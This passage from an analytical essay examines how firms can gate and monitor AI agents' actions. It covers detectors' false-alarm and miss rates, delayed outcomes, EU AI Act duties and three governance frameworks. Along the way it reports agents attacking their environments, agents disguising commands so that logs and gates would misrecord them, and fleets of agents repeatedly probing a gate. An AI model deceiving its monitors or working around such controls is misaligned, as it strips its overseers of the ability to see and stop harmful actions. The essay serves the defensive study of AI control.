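Human review has other weaknesses. Errico cites research showing that attackers can forge approval prompts, so that what a reviewer approves differs from what runs. Kaptein and colleagues add that by the time an agent reaches the point of approval, it may have taken steps that are harmless individually but together already amount to a violation.

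*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) formalises the claim that rules cover only what somebody foresaw. In its setup, a gate checks each action against fixed rules, and a set of acceptable runs is defined when the firm authorises the agent. Whether a run belongs to that set can depend on its overall pattern, such as how often it uses each tool. Two runs can therefore pass every rule even though only one is acceptable, and no calculation from the gate's verdicts alone can tell them apart. In one simulation, low-risk tools fell from 72% of an agent's actions to 26% and medium-risk tools rose from 20% to 70%, but the gate recorded no violations.

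The theorem assumes that rules evaluate each action without regard to earlier actions. Fernandez claims that all familiar practical systems work this way, but Errico's rule against outside email after a session has touched personal data depends on the session's history. The simulation could also hardly have produced a violation, because the agent had no access to any of the forbidden tools. Fernandez's proposed monitor compares recent behaviour with the original pattern. It detected changes 9 to 258 steps after they began, which is too late to stop the first bad action.

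Rules can cover unforeseen harm if they forbid everything by default. If the office agent has no permission to create mailbox rules, it can't use one to forward invoices to a private account, even if nobody thought of that trick. The firm then has to foresee the legitimate actions instead of the harmful ones. This allowlist is effectively a crude novelty detector, and it raises a false alarm whenever the agent needs an action that isn't on the list. It also can't catch harm done with permitted actions, such as a payment to a thief.

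The OpenAI case offers only limited support for the premise about unknown false-alarm rates. The responders investigated the June alert and identified its cause, but misjudged how serious it was. They didn't dismiss the alert as unreliable, and a certified error rate wouldn't have corrected their misjudgment. OpenAI now expects staff who are paged about a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm can therefore halt an experiment, so the false-alarm rate matters more than it did in June.

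The rate also matters for judging what would have prevented the attack. OpenAI reports that its automatic reviewer, which checks certain tool calls before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't say how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. OpenAI also says that its production safeguards would have flagged the evaluation's high-risk outputs as unsafe. But the evaluation asked agents to write working exploits, so those safeguards might have blocked the assigned work along with the attack.

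Still, a measured error rate may be enough. Claude Code's auto mode has measured error rates but no certificate, and companies use it. An auditor can check a measured rate by having people relabel a sample of the gate's decisions. The argument therefore supports a narrower need than its conclusion states. When an agent's job requires permission to take irreversible actions that are too numerous for careful review, those actions need a further check whose error rate has at least been measured.

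### Objections and replies

Permissions and isolation are simpler and more dependable than any detector. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, discusses a similar incident involving Google's Gemini in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*. He says the missing controls were network isolation, a list of permitted targets, narrowly scoped credentials and an independent authorisation check before each action. Most of these need no statistics. An agent without a bank credential can't make a payment, however unusual or well disguised the attempt. The AISI and Anthropic cases fit this view, and even OpenAI responded partly by adding isolation, including removing the package server from the environment.

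The OpenAI case shows that isolation can fail through a flaw nobody knew about, but the stronger reply is that some agents need dangerous permissions to do their work. An office agent that pays suppliers must be able to send money, and if it may pay new suppliers, it can also pay a thief who poses as one. Sirkkavaara (2026), in *Article 14 at runtime*, describes an agent that can read, export and delete data, where each call looks harmless but the sequence can amount to theft. Remy Wehrung, commenting on the post, asks why anyone gave one agent all three permissions. Where the job allows it, dividing them between two agents would reduce the risk without a detector.

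Unusual actions are often harmless, as the office examples showed, and the incidents show that harmful actions can be ordinary. Trying weak passwords, for example, is ordinary behaviour in a hacking exercise. Defenders of detection reply that the detector only has to choose which actions a person reviews. Sirkkavaara compares this with banks, which score every transaction and send a small share to staff. The comparison is imperfect because banks can learn from many confirmed frauds, while a firm with a new agent has no confirmed cases. The firm may therefore have to rely on unusualness without knowing how much harm that will catch.

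Even when harmful actions are rare, missing them can cost much more than false alarms, so a guarantee that covers only false alarms may leave the larger cost uncontrolled. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, one of which would cause 50,000 euros of damage, and reviewing a flagged action costs two euros. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms cost about 200 euros a day. Halving that rate would save about 100 euros a day, while catching one percentage point more of the harmful actions would save an average of 500.

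The best reply is that false alarms also cause misses, because they wear out reviewers. Suppose one detector catches 90% of harmful actions but raises so many false alarms that reviewers approve half of the harmful actions it catches. Together, the detector and reviewers stop 45% of harmful actions. With a detector that catches only 70% but raises few enough false alarms that reviewers block 90% of those, they stop 63%. These numbers are invented, but a firm could measure its own by planting known harmful actions among the real alarms.

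The response to an alarm matters as well. If 700 agents each make one attack attempt and a gate independently catches 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.9%. Agents that share discoveries may need only one success. But a gate that catches just 1% of attempts has the same 99.9% chance of raising at least one alarm. If that alarm stops every agent, a weak detector may do more good than a strong one that blocks single actions and lets the agents continue. (In practice, agents running the same model would probably make similar attempts, so the gate's errors would not be independent.)

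A certificate can also give false assurance when its assumptions fail. The firm may relax other controls because it trusts a 1% bound that stopped holding when the agent first reacted to a block. The incident also raises the risk that the record is wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some commands as different ones, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. If such a disguise worked on a gate, the gate would score a command that never ran.

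An uncertified gate depends on similar but unstated assumptions, and a stated false-alarm bound is at least easy to test. If reviewers check every alarm, the firm can count the false ones. At a true false-alarm rate of 1%, it should expect about 10 false alarms in 1,000 ordinary actions. The chance of 20 or more is about 0.3% if the actions are independent, so a count that high is good evidence that a 1% bound has failed. The count does not measure how many out-of-distribution actions the gate misses.

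### Evidence when outcomes arrive late

Misses are hard to count because the firm may learn of them weeks later, for instance when a supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and learning its outcome the blind period. It proposes scoring the evidence behind a decision system by its completeness, freshness, reliability and representativeness, to show the people responsible whether they still have enough evidence to rely on the system.

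Solozobov tested the idea on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, with artificial changes and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without outcome labels. Monitoring without these labels detected every change that altered the inputs, but none that altered only the correct answers. After 60 days without outcomes, the evidence score was 0.418 when nothing had changed and 0.242 under the undetected kind of change. An operator would presumably not know that the lower figure applied. Solozobov also did not specify what score should make a firm pause or escalate, and did not test agents.

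An evidence standard for action gates should treat the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately. A reviewer can usually judge an alarm within minutes, so the firm can report last week's false-alarm rate. If outcomes take 30 days to become known and the agent takes 200 actions a day, the outcomes of about 6,000 recent actions are unknown, so the firm can measure the miss rate only for the gate as it was a month ago, possibly with an older model. A firm could shorten the delay by auditing a random sample of allowed actions, but harmful actions are so rare that a small sample would probably contain none.

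### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that pays a firm's invoices would probably not qualify as high-risk.

In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues expected the high-risk duties to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

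Four articles come closest to the argument for a detector.

| Article | Main requirement | Does it name an error rate? | Does it require a decision on each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Manage risks throughout the system's life and test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | No figure; the thresholds must suit the system's purpose | No |
| 12, record-keeping | Log relevant events automatically | No | No |
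| 14, human oversight | Let people monitor the system, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it | No | Only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use | No figure; the provider declares the metrics | No |

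A gate with a known false-alarm rate could help a provider meet Articles 9 and 14, but the Act doesn't require one. Article 15's accuracy duty applies to the high-risk system, so it would cover a gate's false alarms only if the gate counted as part of that system.

In a post on Futurium, a discussion site hosted by the European Commission, Sirkkavaara reads more into the Act, arguing that human oversight of agents under Article 14 requires a recorded decision on every consequential action and a risk score with a calibrated range of uncertainty. Sirkkavaara also asks for tamper-evident logs and continuing recalibration. This is Sirkkavaara's interpretation, not the Commission's, and the post also promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that implements these ideas. Sirkkavaara acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical architecture.

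Among other things, the post calls for coverage guarantees that hold as the distribution shifts, and it names an adaptive conformal method that could provide them. The basic version, adaptive conformal inference, guarantees only an average error rate over the long run, not an error rate for the pending payment.

### How three frameworks fill the detector's place

Proposals for runtime governance generally include a component that judges whether an action is acceptable. Three of these proposals make different assumptions about how accurate that component is.

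| Framework | What judges the action | What it assumes about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on Paths (Kaptein and colleagues) | A function that returns the probability of a policy violation | That the probabilities are right |
| AARM (Errico) | Fixed rules and a check against the user's intent | That the check can recognise when it lacks enough information |
| RiskGate (Marín and Chaudhary) | Statistical estimates of risk from recent behaviour | That the estimates capture the risks a single action doesn't reveal |

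Kaptein and colleagues' function takes the agent's identity, the run so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation. A policy engine uses the resulting probabilities to keep the expected number of violations within a limit. Kaptein and colleagues assert that firms can build such functions, but they report no experiments and list risk calibration as an open problem.

The limit is meaningful only if the function's probabilities are correct. If the function returns 0.1% for actions that break policy 1% of the time, a firm that allows one violation per 1,000 actions will get ten. Correct probabilities would fix this, but they wouldn't limit false alarms, as the E-valuator example showed with successful runs that had low estimated chances of success.

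Errico's specification states what a gate must do and leaves the method to whoever builds it. The gate uses context as well as fixed rules. For example, deleting records is normally forbidden, but the gate can allow it if the user asked the agent to clean up test data.

The gate defers an action when the context is insufficient or contradictory. In Errico's example, an agent starts to change credentials outside the usual maintenance window. A detector of unusual actions would fit well here, because the timing makes the action suspicious and deferral doesn't treat it as harmful. The detector's false-alarm rate would then determine how much legitimate work the gate delays.

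RiskGate makes the most explicit use of statistics. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, allow an action $x$ only if

$$S(x) \ge U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $S$ estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. $U$ measures drift in the agent's behaviour, $SB$ measures unequal treatment of different groups of people, and $RG$ measures the risk that an action poses as part of a sequence. The sequence check could catch several transfers just under a reporting limit, but it matches patterns, so somebody has to anticipate the pattern.

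The drift term compares the distribution of recent tool calls and transaction outcomes with a reference. RiskGate uses simulation to set a threshold for each of these two channels and adjusts for testing both. This is closer to a stated bound than anything in the other two frameworks. But it applies to a window of recent actions, so, like the stream monitors, it is poorly suited to judging a single pending payment. Marín and Chaudhary leave the quantitative evaluation for later work.

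RiskGate's treatment of errors also conflicts with its stated aim. Marín and Chaudhary say they would rather accept some false alarms than miss a violation, but the part of the system that learns a threshold receives a penalty of 2 for a false alarm and only 1 for a miss. If correct decisions earn equal rewards, blocking an action that has probability $p$ of being harmful incurs an average penalty of $2(1-p)$, and allowing it incurs an average penalty of $p$. Minimizing the average penalty then means blocking only when $p$ exceeds two-thirds, so the gate would let through a payment with a 60% chance of being fraudulent.
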